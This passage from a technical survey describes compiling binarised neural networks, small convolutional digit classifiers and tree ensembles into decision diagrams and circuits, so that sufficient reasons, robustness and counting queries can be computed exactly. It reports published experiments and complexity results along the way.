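A block is one layer of neurons with its normalisation and step activations. The encoder gives each neuron j a new variable yⱼ and builds an OBDD that is true exactly when yⱼ matches whether the neuron's constraint holds. It conjoins these OBDDs with the region's OBDD to get a relation between the images in the region and the block's outputs. To add the next block, the encoder conjoins this relation with the next block's and removes the variables between them, keeping each pair of image and output for which some values of those variables satisfy both relations.

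Zhang and colleagues also compute which output patterns can occur in the region and pass only those to the next block. One example is a network with 100 input pixels and hidden layers of 50 and 20 neurons, with a region that allows up to two pixel flips. The region contains 5,051 images, so the first block can output at most 5,051 of the 2⁵⁰ conceivable patterns. In their 2023 tests, this network took under a second with the restriction. Without it, every run exceeded eight hours or 256 gigabytes of memory.

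The order of the joins also affects the running time. Encoding each half of a layer separately and then joining the halves, instead of adding one neuron at a time, cut one run from 6,319 to 1,599 seconds. Both orders need the same number of joins, but joining halves keeps the intermediate diagrams smaller.

### Regions and networks within reach

The 2023 experiments used ten images per network, with 39 parallel workers and limits of eight hours and 256 gigabytes. Average times in seconds for some of the networks trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, were:

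| Inputs | Hidden layers | 3 flips | 4 flips | 5 flips | Failures at 5 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 3.3 | 64 | 734 | none |
| 100 | 50, 20 | 1.7 | 5.6 | 50 | none |
| 100 | 100, 50 | 5.9 | 45 | 1,086 | 2 of 10 |
| 400 | 100 | 30 | 401 | 8,938 | 8 of 10 |
| 784 | 100 | 102 | 1,962 | 5,702 | 8 of 10 |
| 784 | 50, 50, 50, 50 | 45 | 38 | 272 | none |

The network with 784 inputs and one hidden layer also failed on one image at four flips. The averages exclude failed runs, so they understate the difficulty of the networks that failed most often. Across all twelve networks in this experiment, every run finished at up to three flips, 119 of 120 finished at four, and 95 of 120 finished at five.

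Four hidden layers of 50 neurons were much easier than one layer of 100. The 2021 experiments, which ran on a single core, suggest that the width of the first layer matters in particular. At six flips, where the region contains about 319 trillion images, a network with 784 inputs and hidden layers of 30, 50, 50 and 50 neurons took 238 seconds on average. Widening the first layer to 50 raised this to 11,058 seconds, with one failure. This fits the counter argument by Marzouk and colleagues, in which the amount of computation depends mainly on the first hidden layer's width.

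These networks are still only modestly accurate. The two with four hidden layers label about 87% and 88% of MNIST test images correctly, and the smaller ones in the table do worse. The experiments show that the method can handle a few hundred neurons in a small input region, but not that it would work for a network accurate enough to be worth deploying.

Zhang and colleagues also used their exact counts to check NPAQ, a tool that estimates the number of misclassified images, with a stated guarantee of being within a factor of 1.8 with a probability of at least 80%. Of the 115 estimates that NPAQ finished, 89 (77%) were within that range. This is too close to 80% to show that the guarantee fails, but some estimates were far off. The diagrams were also 5 to 1,340 times faster than NPAQ on average, depending on the network and region.

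### Reasons and essential features for a handwritten 1

Zhang and colleagues examined how the network with four hidden layers of 50 neurons classified an image of a 1 when only the 28 pixels in the top row could change. They found one sufficient reason for the label 2 and another for the label 5. Both labels occur in this region, so changing the top row alone can alter the network's answer, although handwritten digits in MNIST normally leave that row blank.

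They state that changing any one pixel in such a reason would change the prediction, which is stronger than what minimality guarantees. Minimality guarantees only that if one pixel is no longer fixed, some image in the region that matches the remaining fixed pixels gets a different label. That image may also differ in pixels outside the reason.

They also computed essential features, the pixel values shared by every image in the region that receives a given label. For the same image of a 1, they allowed four pixel flips anywhere and computed the essential features for the labels 2 and 5. Essential features describe a whole group of images, unlike the necessary reasons for one decision.

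The limit on flips can make a pixel essential even if it has no effect on the network's output. Suppose an image's label changes only when at least four of ten particular pixels are flipped. If the region allows up to four flips, every relabelled image has all four among those ten, so the other 774 pixels all count as essential. If the region allowed five flips, none of those 774 would be essential.

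### Final size against intermediate size

Zhang and colleagues compared the two methods directly on Shih's fully connected network:

| Image | Flips | Nodes, learned | Nodes, encoded | Learning | Encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 2,202 | 2,437 | 2,210 s | 0.01 s |
| 8 | 7 | 2,431 | 2,907 | 3,231 s | 0.03 s |
| smile | 5 | 12,297 | 13,127 | 25,645 s | 0.09 s |
| smile | 7 | unfinished | 55,898 | over 8 hours | 0.52 s |

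The final diagrams are similar in size, so their size does not explain the gap. The learned ones are a little smaller here, probably because they may give any output outside the region, while the encoded ones always output no there. The learner needs a SAT query for each node in the final diagram, however simple the network is. The encoder's work depends instead on the size of the diagrams it builds along the way, which stay small for this network because its five hidden neurons can produce at most 32 patterns.

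The learner could do better than the encoder on a wide network whose label rarely changes within the region. The 2021 network with a first layer of 30 neurons kept the correct label for one image of a 2 under any six flips, so its decision function for that label is always "yes" in that region. Yet the encoder took over three hours to extend the region from three flips to six, because it still had to track the hidden neurons' outputs. The learner would need only one or two equivalence queries, although even one query about a network of this size might be hard for a SAT solver. The direct comparison did not include such a case, so the encoder's huge lead on a network with five hidden neurons may not be typical.

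More recent work on the same networks uses solvers and model counters, which count satisfying inputs without producing a diagram for later queries. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* takes this approach and argues that existing methods either scale poorly or are prone to soundness errors, where a program may report a false result as proven. Compilers can have such bugs too. Shih checked his diagrams for small regions by going through every image, but this is impractical for regions with trillions of images.

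## Binary convolutional networks: what compiled digit classifiers revealed

In 2020, Shi and colleagues compiled convolutional networks with 256 input pixels, although even a fully connected network with 64 inputs can be too large to compile for all possible images. Convolution helps because each neuron takes input from only a small patch of the image.

### A small formula copied across the image

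A filter is a small grid of weights. The network lays it over one patch of the image, adds up the weighted pixels and applies the activation. It then moves the filter along by a fixed number of pixels, the stride, and repeats. With black-and-white pixels and a step activation, the filter is a linear classifier of the few pixels in each patch.

For example, a 2 × 2 filter might have weights of +1 in the left column and −1 in the right, and output 1 if the weighted sum of its pixels is at least 1. If the left pixels are a and c and the right ones are b and d, it outputs 1 when a + c − b − d ≥ 1. This holds when at least three of a, c, ¬b and ¬d are true, so the filter detects a vertical edge even if one pixel is wrong. Its OBDD has six test nodes. The compiler builds this diagram once and renames the pixels for every other patch.

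Many convolutional networks also contain max-pooling layers, which output the largest value in each small group of neurons. When the values are all 0s and 1s, the largest is 1 if any of them is 1, so max-pooling is an or-gate. Pooling gives the same result before or after the step function, because the largest of several totals reaches the threshold exactly when at least one of them does. The last layer is one more neuron, which chooses between the two classes.

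Shi and colleagues used a 3 × 3 filter followed by a 2 × 2 filter, with a stride of 2, on images of 16 × 16 pixels. In the simplest version of this design, each layer has one filter and the network adds no blank pixels around the edge:

| Layer | Neurons that affect the output | Inputs per neuron | Test nodes per neuron, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 filter | 36 | 9 | 65 |
| 2 × 2 filter | 9 | 4 | 10 |
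| Output | 1 | 9 | 65 |

The node limits come from Chan and Darwiche's bound and hold for any real weights. For a neuron that takes all 256 pixels as input, the same bound is on the order of 2¹²⁸ nodes.

Nine inputs allow only 512 possible patches, and Tang, Hatano and Takimoto (2023), in *Boosting-based Construction of BDDs for Linear Threshold Functions*, feed all of them to a learning algorithm that grows a diagram level by level. Their diagrams may test the same pixel more than once on a path, which OBDDs do not allow. For ten digit-classifying networks of a similar design, the circuits for the whole network had 1,595 to 4,963 gates, compared with 3,994 to 6,049 when built from OBDDs. Rounding the weights, which helps so much with large neurons, produced larger circuits here, with 37,474 to 57,511 gates. All these circuits are exact but not yet tractable.

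Small patches also help when the compiler joins the neurons into a tractable circuit. In the simplest version, each second-layer neuron depends on a block of 5 × 5 pixels, and adjacent blocks share only one line of five pixels. If the top five rows are read first, the rest of the decision depends only on three second-layer outputs and the 13 pixels that the network uses in the fifth row. The 2⁶⁵ possible settings of the pixels read so far therefore reduce to at most 2¹⁶, or 65,536, distinct cases. In a fully connected network, every first-layer neuron's sum would still be incomplete at that point.

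### Three pixels that guarantee a 0

For the case study, Shi and colleagues trained networks on two digits at a time. The network for 0 and 1, which compiled into the SDD with 5,900 nodes, was 98.74% accurate. Replacing the smooth activations used in training with steps does not have to reduce accuracy much. When Tang and colleagues did this to a network trained on the same two digits, its accuracy dropped from 99.73% to 99.22%. Telling a 0 from a 1 was not difficult for neural networks in 2020, so the case study is useful for what the circuit revealed about the network.

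For one correctly classified 0, Shi and colleagues found that three white pixels were a sufficient reason for the network's output. If those three are white, the network outputs 0 whatever the other 253 pixels are. The three pixels are white in about 10⁷⁶ images, an eighth of all possible ones. Shi and colleagues filled in the other pixels to make images that look nothing like a 0 but are still labelled 0 by the network.

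The fooling images aren't necessarily errors, because a network with two labels must assign one of them even to a drawing of a face. The three-pixel reason is more serious, because turning those three pixels white changes the label of any image labelled 1 to 0, however neatly the digit is written.

The same argument works for any classifier with yes/no features. If one label has a sufficient reason of m pixels, then flipping at most m pixels will give any other image that label. Short reasons are easier to read, but they are also a sign that an image classifier is fragile.

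### Reasons that must hold for noise

Nearly all of the 10⁷⁶ images look like random noise that nobody will ever ask the network to classify, which is a common objection to exact explanations. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, argue that sufficient reasons become needlessly long because they must hold for combinations of values that never occur. They also distrust contrastive explanations that rely on such combinations.

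One reply is that noise shows what the network relies on. Training images contain many regularities, and a network that has learned only a few of them can still score well on a test set from the same source. The three white pixels show that this network has that weakness. It also affects real images, since flipping three pixels is enough to make the network classify a 1 as a 0.

Another approach is to exclude the impossible inputs. Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, describe the possible instances with a formula κ and compute the ordinary sufficient reasons of κ → f, where f is the decision function. The previous section used the same construction for regions, but κ can be any constraint. This formula treats impossible instances as if they received the decision being explained. Using κ ∧ f, which may seem more natural,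 treats them as if they received the opposite decision and gives the longest reasons, because each reason must also guarantee that the instance is possible.

In their example, a company uses a classifier to shortlist graduates based on four courses. One student took probability and artificial intelligence but not logic or knowledge representation. Without constraints, the only sufficient reason for shortlisting this student is

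¬Logic ∧ Probability ∧ AI.

Nobody can take the AI course without having taken probability, so the constrained reason is just ¬Logic ∧ AI.

Gorji and Rubin prove that every unconstrained reason contains a constrained one, so adding constraints never makes the shortest reason longer. It can increase the number of reasons, however. A decision tree's classification of one tic-tac-toe board had 8 reasons without constraints, 11 when no square could hold both an X and an O, and 46 when the players also had to take turns.

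They tested only decision trees. Yu and colleagues also tested binarised networks, though fully connected ones. They obtain constraints automatically by treating each feature in turn as if it were the class and learning rules that predict it from the other features without exceptions in the training data. In a census dataset, for instance, anyone recorded as a husband is also recorded as married. With these rules, the average sizes of the smallest explanations for the binarised networks changed as follows:

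| Dataset | Features | Sufficient reason, without rules | With rules | Contrastive explanation, without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 65 | 7.51 | 3.00 | 1.40 | 2.15 |
| compas | 16 | 4.40 | 2.79 | 1.19 | 1.30 |
| lending | 35 | 4.36 | 2.49 | 1.35 | 1.90 |
| recidivism | 29 | 7.01 | 4.01 | 1.42 | 1.82 |

Contrastive explanations get larger because some changes to a single feature are no longer possible. For example, someone recorded as "not in family" cannot also be recorded as married, so a contrastive explanation must change both family relationship and marital status.

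The rules were over 99% accurate on held-out data, but there were nearly 2,000 per dataset on average, so a new case can easily violate one. An explanation that depends on that rule then guarantees nothing about the case. Yu and colleagues therefore list the rules behind each explanation so that a person can check them. They use solvers and consider compilation into decision diagrams impractical for problems of this size, because the diagrams tend to grow very rapidly as features are added.

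Adding a constraint to an OBDD classifier takes only polynomial time if the constraint also has a small OBDD with the same feature order. With handwriting, the difficulty is finding a formula that is true of exactly the images that look like digits, and a limit on pixel flips is a crude substitute.

Constraints can also undermine the first reply. In *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, Cooper and Amgoud (2024) describe a classifier that outputs yes exactly when feature A is negative. If A can be positive only when B is, then a negative B guarantees a negative A, so "B is negative" becomes a sufficient reason for a yes, although the classifier never uses B. A constraint linking neighbouring pixels could likewise produce reasons based on pixels that an image classifier does not use.

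The number of such reasons can be very large. Suppose a classifier with 21 features uses only the last one, and a constraint makes this feature positive exactly when at least ten of the others are. When all the features are positive, any ten of the first twenty form a sufficient reason, which gives 184,756 reasons. The last feature alone is also a sufficient reason, and it is the only one that describes what the classifier does.

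Cooper and Amgoud solve this by comparing the possible instances that each reason covers. They discard a reason if another covers all the same instances and more. In the first example, "A is negative" covers everything that "B is negative" covers, and also the case where only B is positive, so only "A is negative" remains.

This rule can favour longer reasons. Gorji and Rubin explain a prediction about a patient with a head injury in two ways. Both explanations include the same motor response and pupil reaction, but the first adds that the patient is in age group 1, and the second adds that the patient is in neither group 6 nor group 7. The first is shorter, but the second applies to more patients, so the coverage rule would keep only the second. Gorji and Rubin see no general ground for preferring either and return both. The coverage rule also makes finding a reason much harder in the worst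 case. Cooper and Amgoud reduce the computation by checking only a sample of the possible instances, but the resulting reasons may then be inconsistent with one another.

### From one image to the average

An instance's robustness is the smallest number of changes that reverses the classifier's decision. Computing it on an OBDD takes linear time. Tang and colleagues compute it without a tractable circuit by using a SAT solver to check whether any image within one flip has a different label, then within two flips, and so on.

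Shi and colleagues went further and showed how to compute the average robustness over all instances from an OBDD or SDD. With r(x) for the robustness of instance x, this is

$$\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_x r(x).$$

One can compute this sum without visiting each instance. Let f₀ be the decision function, and let fₖ₊₁ be true of an instance if fₖ is true of it and of all n instances that differ from it in one feature. Then fₖ is true of exactly the yes-instances whose classification cannot be changed by k or fewer feature flips. A yes-instance with robustness 3 satisfies f₀, f₁ and f₂ but not f₃, so adding up the number of instances that satisfy each function counts it three times. The total is therefore the sum of the robustness values for all yes-instances. Starting from ¬f₀ instead gives the sum for the no-instances.

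For the admissions classifier, six applicants satisfy f₀, and only the applicant with every attribute satisfies f₁. On the rejected side, the corresponding counts are ten and three. No applicant on either side can withstand two changes. The total is 6 + 1 + 10 + 3 = 20, which gives an average robustness of 20/16, or 1.25.

Each step uses only operations that OBDDs and SDDs support: swapping a feature's two values in the circuit to flip it, joining circuits by "and", and counting. However, a 256-pixel network needs up to 256 joins per level, and each join can enlarge the circuit, so the whole calculation is not guaranteed to run in polynomial time.

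### Two accurate networks with different robustness

Shi and colleagues trained two networks of the same design to tell 1 from 2:

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.18% | 96.93% |
| Average robustness, all images | 11.77 | 3.62 |
| Maximum robustness | 27 | 13 |
| Average robustness, test images | 4.47 | 2.61 |

The accuracies differ by just over one percentage point, but the average robustness over all images differs by a factor of more than three. The maximum robustness also limits how short a sufficient reason can be. In the first network, some image keeps its label under any 26 pixel flips, so every sufficient reason for the opposite label must contain at least 27 pixels. If a shorter reason existed, setting its pixels in that image would change the label with at most 26 flips.

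A high average robustness over all images can be misleading, because a classifier can achieve it by giving nearly every image the same label. A classifier that outputs 1 for everything except a completely black image has an average robustness of 128 but is useless. Harper's theorem, a classical result about sets of binary strings, implies that a classifier of 256-pixel images that gives each label to half of all possible images can have an average robustness of at most about 6.9. The first network's average of 11.77 therefore means that it gives the same label to more than nine-tenths of all possible images.

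The two networks are probably closer on test images largely because training pushes both to separate the same 1s from the same 2s, so both have to change their answer somewhere between those images. Training hardly restricts what they do with noise, where one network can be far more lopsided than the other. Tang and colleagues consider the average over all images practically meaningless and use only images from the dataset. That seems right for measuring reliability in use, although the difference between the two averages still reveals something about the network.

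The first network is still 1.7 times as robust on test images, so its advantage isn't only an effect of noise. Tang and colleagues' ten networks for 0 and 1 vary even more, averaging from 1.83 to 7.87 flips on dataset images, and test-set accuracy does not reveal such differences.

### Unused and one-directional pixels

Shi and colleagues also used the compiled circuits to find pixels that the network never uses and pixels that can change its decision in only one direction. A pixel is one-directional if every image that gets a certain label with the pixel black also gets it with the pixel white, or the other way round.

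The network's layout may account for part of this. In the simplest version of the design, the 3 × 3 filter fits at 49 positions, but the 2 × 2 filter can use only 36 of the resulting outputs. The three rightmost columns and three bottom rows of the image then have no effect, so 87 of the 256 pixels are unused before training starts.

The same version also guarantees some one-directional pixels. A pixel at the centre of a 3 × 3 patch belongs to no other patch, so it feeds only one first-layer neuron. That neuron feeds only one second-layer neuron, which feeds the output neuron. The signs of the three weights along this single path fix the pixel's direction. This applies to 36 pixels, except any that turn out to be unused. Pixels on the edge between patches can have several paths with opposite effects, and so can any pixel if a layer has several filters.

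The direction of a pixel's effect also restricts the explanations. If turning a pixel white can never change the label from 1 to something else, then no sufficient reason for the label 1 includes that pixel being black.

### No larger network since

The 16 × 16 digit classifiers still appear to be the largest convolutional networks anyone has compiled for all possible inputs. Tang and colleagues' networks from 2023 are the same size. Zhang and colleagues compiled 784-pixel networks, but these are fully connected, and their diagrams cover only images within a few pixel flips of a given image.

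Solvers can handle larger convolutional networks when explaining one decision at a time. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) uses the network verifier Marabou to explain convolutional networks for handwritten digits, traffic signs and the ten object categories of the CIFAR10 dataset. The colour images have 32 × 32 pixels with three values each, or 3,072 inputs, twelve times as many as the compiled digit classifiers take. This approach doesn't produce a circuit that could be used to count images or compute average robustness.

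Researchers have also designed convolutional networks in which each filter has few enough inputs to be written out as a truth table. One such network reaches 41% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Its logic circuit is exact, but counting and similar questions remain hard because the gates share inputs, as they did in the exclusive-or network before its circuit was rebuilt as an SDD.

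Ordinary convolutional networks also lose the advantage of small patches in their deeper layers, where a 3 × 3 filter reads nine values from the output of every filter in the previous layer. If that layer has 64 filters, each neuron has 576 inputs, more than twice the number of pixels in the digit images used with the compiled classifiers.

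## Decision trees, random forests and boosted trees

A decision tree is already a graph of tests, which the compiler has to build for a neural network. Each internal node tests a feature, each branch stands for some of the feature's values, and each leaf assigns a class. A decision graph is the same except that several branches can lead to one node, so OBDDs and ODDs are special cases of decision graphs.

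### Reading the formula off the tree

Take an invented tree that decides on loan applications:

- If the applicant has no debts, check the years in the current job. More than three means yes, and three or fewer means no.
- If the applicant has debts, check for a guarantor. Having one means yes, and having none means no.

Choi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Symbolically Encoding the Behavior of Random Forests*, obtain a class formula by joining with "or" all the paths that end in the class. With D for debts, J for years in the job and G for a guarantor, the formula for a yes is

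(¬D ∧ J > 3) ∨ (D ∧ G).

A decision graph can have exponentially many paths, so *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* goes branch by branch instead. For each branch, either the instance does not take it or the rest of the graph leads to the class. Joining these conditions with "and" gives an equivalent formula in linear time:

(D ∨ J > 3) ∧ (¬D ∨ G).

Now take an applicant with no debts, five years in her job and a guarantor. The only condition in the formula that she does not meet is D. Replacing it with "false", as before, gives her complete reason:

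(J > 3) ∧ (¬D ∨ G).

The decision about her has two sufficient reasons: her years in the job together with her lack of debts, and her years in the job together with her guarantor. Her path through the tree shows only the first.

She also has two necessary reasons, J > 3 and ¬D ∨ G. A decision never has more necessary reasons than the tree has leaves of other classes, which here is two. The number of sufficient reasons has no such limit. One tested tree, with 6,681 nodes, sorts small pictures of clothing from the Fashion-MNIST dataset into ten classes. Its decisions had about 105 necessary reasons on average, but listing all the sufficient reasons took over a minute for 657 of 1,000 pictures. Finding only the shortest sufficient reasons is NP-hard even for a single tree, but that search ran out of time on only 8 pictures.

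### Numbers become intervals

Dividing a numerical feature into ranges before compiling a model can change its decisions. With trees this doesn't happen, because a tree uses a number only by comparing it with thresholds. Suppose one tree in a forest tests whether J is above 3 and another tests whether it is above 7:

| Years in the job | J > 3? | J > 7? |
|---|---|---|
| up to 3 | no | no |
| over 3, up to 7 | yes | no |
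| over 7 | yes | yes |

Someone with 3.1 years and someone with 6.9 years get the same result on every test of J, so replacing the number with its interval changes no decision. In general, n thresholds give n + 1 intervals. In the Fashion-MNIST tree, no pixel has more than 29 intervals.

A path in a decision tree can test the same numeric feature twice, such as first against 3 and then against 7. The method for computing complete reasons is still exact if each test splits only the values that earlier tests on the path left possible, a condition called the weak test-once property. For example, after the branch "more than 3", the branch "up to 7" must represent only the values above 3 and up to 7.

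Standard logic tools accept only yes/no variables, and Choi and colleagues show that a careless translation into these variables loses explanations. Suppose J is encoded by the two variables "J > 3" and "J > 7". No conjunction of these variables and their negations expresses "up to 3 or over 7", so a tool would miss any reason containing that condition. Choi and colleagues use one variable per interval and describe a condition by the intervals it excludes, so this condition becomes "not the middle interval". The rule that exactly one interval applies must then be a premise of the class formula, like the constraints on possible instances in the previous section.

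### Joining the trees by a vote

A random forest is a set of trees, each trained on a random variation of the data, that decide by majority vote. Let the tree above be the first of three:

- Tree 2 votes yes if J is above 7, and otherwise only if there is a guarantor.
- Tree 3 votes yes if there are no debts.

Choi and colleagues feed the trees' class formulas into a majority gate. This gate has to check only three pairs for three trees, but it would have to check about 10²⁹ groups of fifty for 100 trees, so it needs a better design. Choi and colleagues do not test their encoding on any data.

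Ji and Darwiche (2026), in *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI*, use a sorting network to sort the trees' votes. The network is a fixed arrangement of comparators, each of which takes two votes and puts a yes before a no, so its first output is the "or" of the votes and its second is the "and". Once all the votes are sorted, the fiftieth output is true exactly when at least fifty trees vote yes. For 128 inputs, the network needs 1,471 comparators.

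With three or more classes, the votes for one class are not enough information. Four votes out of ten win against 3 and 3 but lose against 1 and 5. Ji and Darwiche therefore compare classes in pairs. Class i has at least as many votes as class j exactly when the trees that vote for i and the trees that do not vote for j add up to at least n, the number of trees. In the losing case, they add up to 4 + 5 = 9, which is less than 10. For k classes and tree formulas of total size S, a class formula has size

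$$O(S + nk \log^2 n).$$

These circuits are small. For 1,000 trees on each of 19 datasets, the slowest compilation took 324 seconds. However, the circuits aren't tractable, because different trees test the same features.

The applicant with five years in her job shows the difficulty. Writing M for the middle interval, her complete reasons in the three trees are M ∧ (¬D ∨ G), G and ¬D. A majority vote over these reasons gives

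(M ∧ G) ∨ (M ∧ ¬D) ∨ (G ∧ ¬D),

which suggests that she needs two favourable facts. In reality, her guarantor is enough. Tree 2 always votes yes for someone with a guarantor, tree 1 does so if the person has debts, and tree 3 does so if not. The second yes-vote comes from a different tree in each case, so looking at the trees separately cannot reveal it. The correct complete reason is

G ∨ (M ∧ ¬D).

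### Forests compiled so far

To make the circuits tractable, Ji and Darwiche turn each tree into a decision graph with yes and no leaves. Each comparator then joins two graphs into a new one, tracking the values each path still allows. The procedure resembles joining two OBDDs, but the graphs don't need a common feature order. They have no useful bound on the procedure's running time.

They tested it on 19 public datasets with trees at most four tests deep. Sizes and times in this selection are averages per class:

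| Dataset | Features | Trees | Nodes before | Nodes when tractable | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| threeOf9 | 9 | 100 | 2,355 | 39 | 1.1 |
| iris | 4 | 100 | 8,851 | 119 | 3.9 |
| banknote | 4 | 100 | 3,080 | 1,783 | 14 |
| shuttle | 9 | 50 | 9,987 | 29,637 | 126 |
| waveform-21 | 21 | 9 | 551 | 341,053 | 156 |
| ionosphere | 34 | 16 | 288 | 581,795 | 455 |
| ann-thyroid | 21 | 100 | 9,407 | 293,176 | 2,228 |
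| wine-recog | 13 | 25 | 1,576 | 2,560,011 | 3,155 |

The number of features seems to matter more than the number of trees. With four features, even 100 trees compile in seconds, and the tractable graph can be smaller than the original circuit because many trees repeat one another. With thirteen features, 25 small trees produce a graph with millions of nodes. The compiler handled at least 50 trees on 12 of the 19 datasets, but practitioners often grow much deeper trees.

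On every dataset, changing fewer than two features was enough on average to reverse a decision. However, a single change may move a number across several intervals, which can be a large change in practice.

### Boosted trees add up scores

Boosting builds trees in sequence, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones, and gives them unequal weights. *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) defines a boosted classifier as a weighted vote. The weights add up to 1, and the answer is yes if the trees voting yes hold more than half of the weight. In the paper's example the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, so the answer can be yes only if the first tree votes yes. Counting that tree's vote twice gives an ordinary forest of four trees, which a forest compiler could handle.

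In many boosted models, each leaf carries a real-valued score instead of a vote. An instance x reaches one leaf in every tree, and the classifier compares the sum of their scores with a threshold:

$$s_1(x) + s_2(x) + \dots + s_m(x) \ge T.$$

Suppose the first loan tree gives a score of 0.7 for no debts and over three years in the job, and 0.2 for debts and a guarantor. Both leaves meant yes when the tree gave only a class. With scores, the first leaf can outweigh a −0.5 from another tree but the second cannot, so a compiler has to keep track of which leaf the instance reached.

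A boosted model compares a weighted sum with a threshold, with leaves in place of features, and the precision of the scores matters again. If every tree tests a single yes/no feature, the model is a linear classifier, so De Colnet's exponential lower bound for linear classifiers applies to some of these models. A random forest of such trees is easier to compile. Its votes count equally, so its weights are small whole numbers and its OBDD has polynomial size.

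### How much harder an ensemble is

Audemard and colleagues compare families of classifiers on nine questions:

- find a sufficient reason, the minimum-cardinality explanations, or the closest instances with the opposite decision
- count or list the instances in a class
- check whether a feature is mandatory in a class, irrelevant to it, or monotone
- measure how far from a typical example the members of its class can be

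For a decision tree, all nine are tractable. For random forests, boosted trees, binary neural networks and binarised networks, all nine are NP-hard.

For forests, the reason is much the same as for the networks with one hidden neuron per clause. Given m clauses, we can build a forest with one small tree per clause, which votes yes if the clause is true, and m − 1 trees that always vote no. The majority vote is then yes only if all m clauses are true, so counting the accepted instances would show whether the clauses can all be true together, which is NP-hard to decide.

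Finding even one sufficient reason is as hard. Audemard and colleagues add a new feature and a clause that requires at least one feature, old or new, to be negative. They then ask for a sufficient reason why the all-positive instance gets a no. If the original clauses contradict one another, every instance gets a no and the empty set is the only sufficient reason. Otherwise, some instance gets a yes, so the empty set is not a sufficient reason.

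The score of nine out of nine flatters decision trees a little, because the list leaves out the shortest sufficient reason. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, include it, and also replace earlier proofs about it that had a gap:

| Question | One tree | One linear classifier | Ensemble of either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set of values sufficient? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
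| Fewest changes that reverse the decision | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Shortest sufficient reason | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Share of completions that keep the decision | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |
| Shapley values, independent features | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-hard |

(Computer scientists believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems would stay hard even for a program that could get any NP question answered instantly.)

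Using smaller trees does not help, according to Bassan and colleagues. The clause construction supports this, since a clause of three literals needs a tree with only three tests. Using fewer trees does help, because a few trees can be combined into one by attaching a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, then a copy of the third to every new leaf, and so on. Three trees with 16 leaves each become one with at most 4,096 leaves, but ten such trees could need over a trillion.

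By contrast, an ensemble of just two linear classifiers is already hard to explain. Suppose both must accept an instance, and one requires a weighted sum to be at least T while the other requires it to be at most T. The pair then accepts only instances whose weights add up to exactly T, so finding one means solving the NP-complete problem of finding a subset with a given sum. If the weights are small whole numbers, a compiler could keep a running total for each classifier.

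### Solvers instead of circuits

Most tools that explain ensembles exactly do not compile them. According to Ji and Darwiche, the tools that handle the most trees translate the forest into clauses and query a SAT solver or a MaxSAT solver, which satisfies as many clauses as possible. These tools usually search for one explanation at a time.

*A Model-Agnostic SAT-based Approach for Symbolic Explanation Enumeration* (2022) uses a typical encoding of a forest. It turns each tree into clauses that rule out the paths to leaves labelled "no", adds a variable to record the tree's vote, and uses a cardinality constraint to require a majority. The forest approximates another classifier, so the explanations are exact for the forest but not necessarily for the original model.

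Such an encoding is not a class formula because of its extra variables. Even for an instance in the class, the encoding is false if an extra variable records a vote that its tree did not cast. The linear-time method for complete reasons therefore does not work on it.

*Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* (2026) also relies on a solver. In answer set programming, a program consists of logical rules, and the solver searches for sets of facts consistent with those rules. In an example with three trees, the program lists every node and leaf, the test results for one instance, and the majority threshold of two votes. Explaining another instance requires a new list of test results and another run of the solver.

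Ji and Darwiche's compiler does most of its computation before it explains any decision. Compiling the ann-thyroid forest of 100 trees took about 37 minutes per class. Listing all the sufficient reasons for a decision from its complete reason then took 0.03 seconds on average.

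## Which architectures remain out of reach, and what stops them

Most neural networks in use today fall outside the families covered so far because they take real-valued inputs, have wide layers with precise weights, or process text of varying length. Only real-valued inputs and inputs of unlimited length can rule out an exact circuit altogether. If a model has finitely many possible inputs, an exact circuit always exists, but it may be too large to store or take too long to build.

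### Real-valued inputs

Tree ensembles can take real-valued features because they compare one feature at a time with a threshold, so splitting each feature's range into finitely many intervals is enough to reproduce every decision. Such intervals don't work for networks with ReLU activations, the most common kind. A ReLU neuron outputs its weighted sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise, so the boundary between two classes consists of flat pieces, usually at an angle to the feature axes.

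The simplest case is a classifier with two features, x and y, each between 0 and 1, that outputs yes when x + y ≥ 1. If someone divides the range of x into finitely many intervals, at least one interval contains two values a < b. When y = 1 − b, the classifier outputs no at x = a and yes at x = b. These two points have the same y and lie in the same interval of x, so no division of y can separate them. Therefore, no finite set of thresholds on single features can reproduce this classifier.

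Dividing each of the two features into ten equal intervals gives 100 cells, ten of which contain both decisions. If inputs are spread evenly, giving each of those ten cells a single label misclassifies 5% of all inputs. Using a hundred intervals per feature reduces the error to 0.5%, but no finite number reduces it to zero. For the same reason, logistic regression on real-valued features cannot be compiled exactly, and neither, in general, can networks with sigmoid or other continuous activations.

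Explanations still exist for such classifiers. For example, at x = 1, y = 0.3, the value of x is a sufficient reason for the yes decision, since y cannot be negative. But these classifiers have no finite circuit over intervals from which to compute all the explanations.

One could instead use conditions such as "this neuron's sum is positive" as the yes/no variables. There are finitely many of them, but they depend on one another. For example, if x + y is above 1.5, it is also above 1. Counting would have to leave out the combinations that no input produces, and the reasons would be in terms of neurons instead of features.

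### Why finite precision does not help much

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so every deployed network is technically a finite function. A quantised network makes this explicit by using low-precision numbers, such as 8-bit integers, for its weights and activations. But a classifier for digit images of 784 pixels with 256 grey levels still has about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible inputs.

Compiling even one neuron of such a network is difficult. Written in binary, the image has 6,272 yes/no inputs. If the weights average 64 in absolute value, the sum W that limits the circuit's size is about 12.8 million, and the table of running totals can have about 160 billion cells. The neuron also outputs an 8-bit number, and each bit needs its own circuit. In a binarised network, the compiler only has to count matching inputs, and each neuron outputs a single bit.

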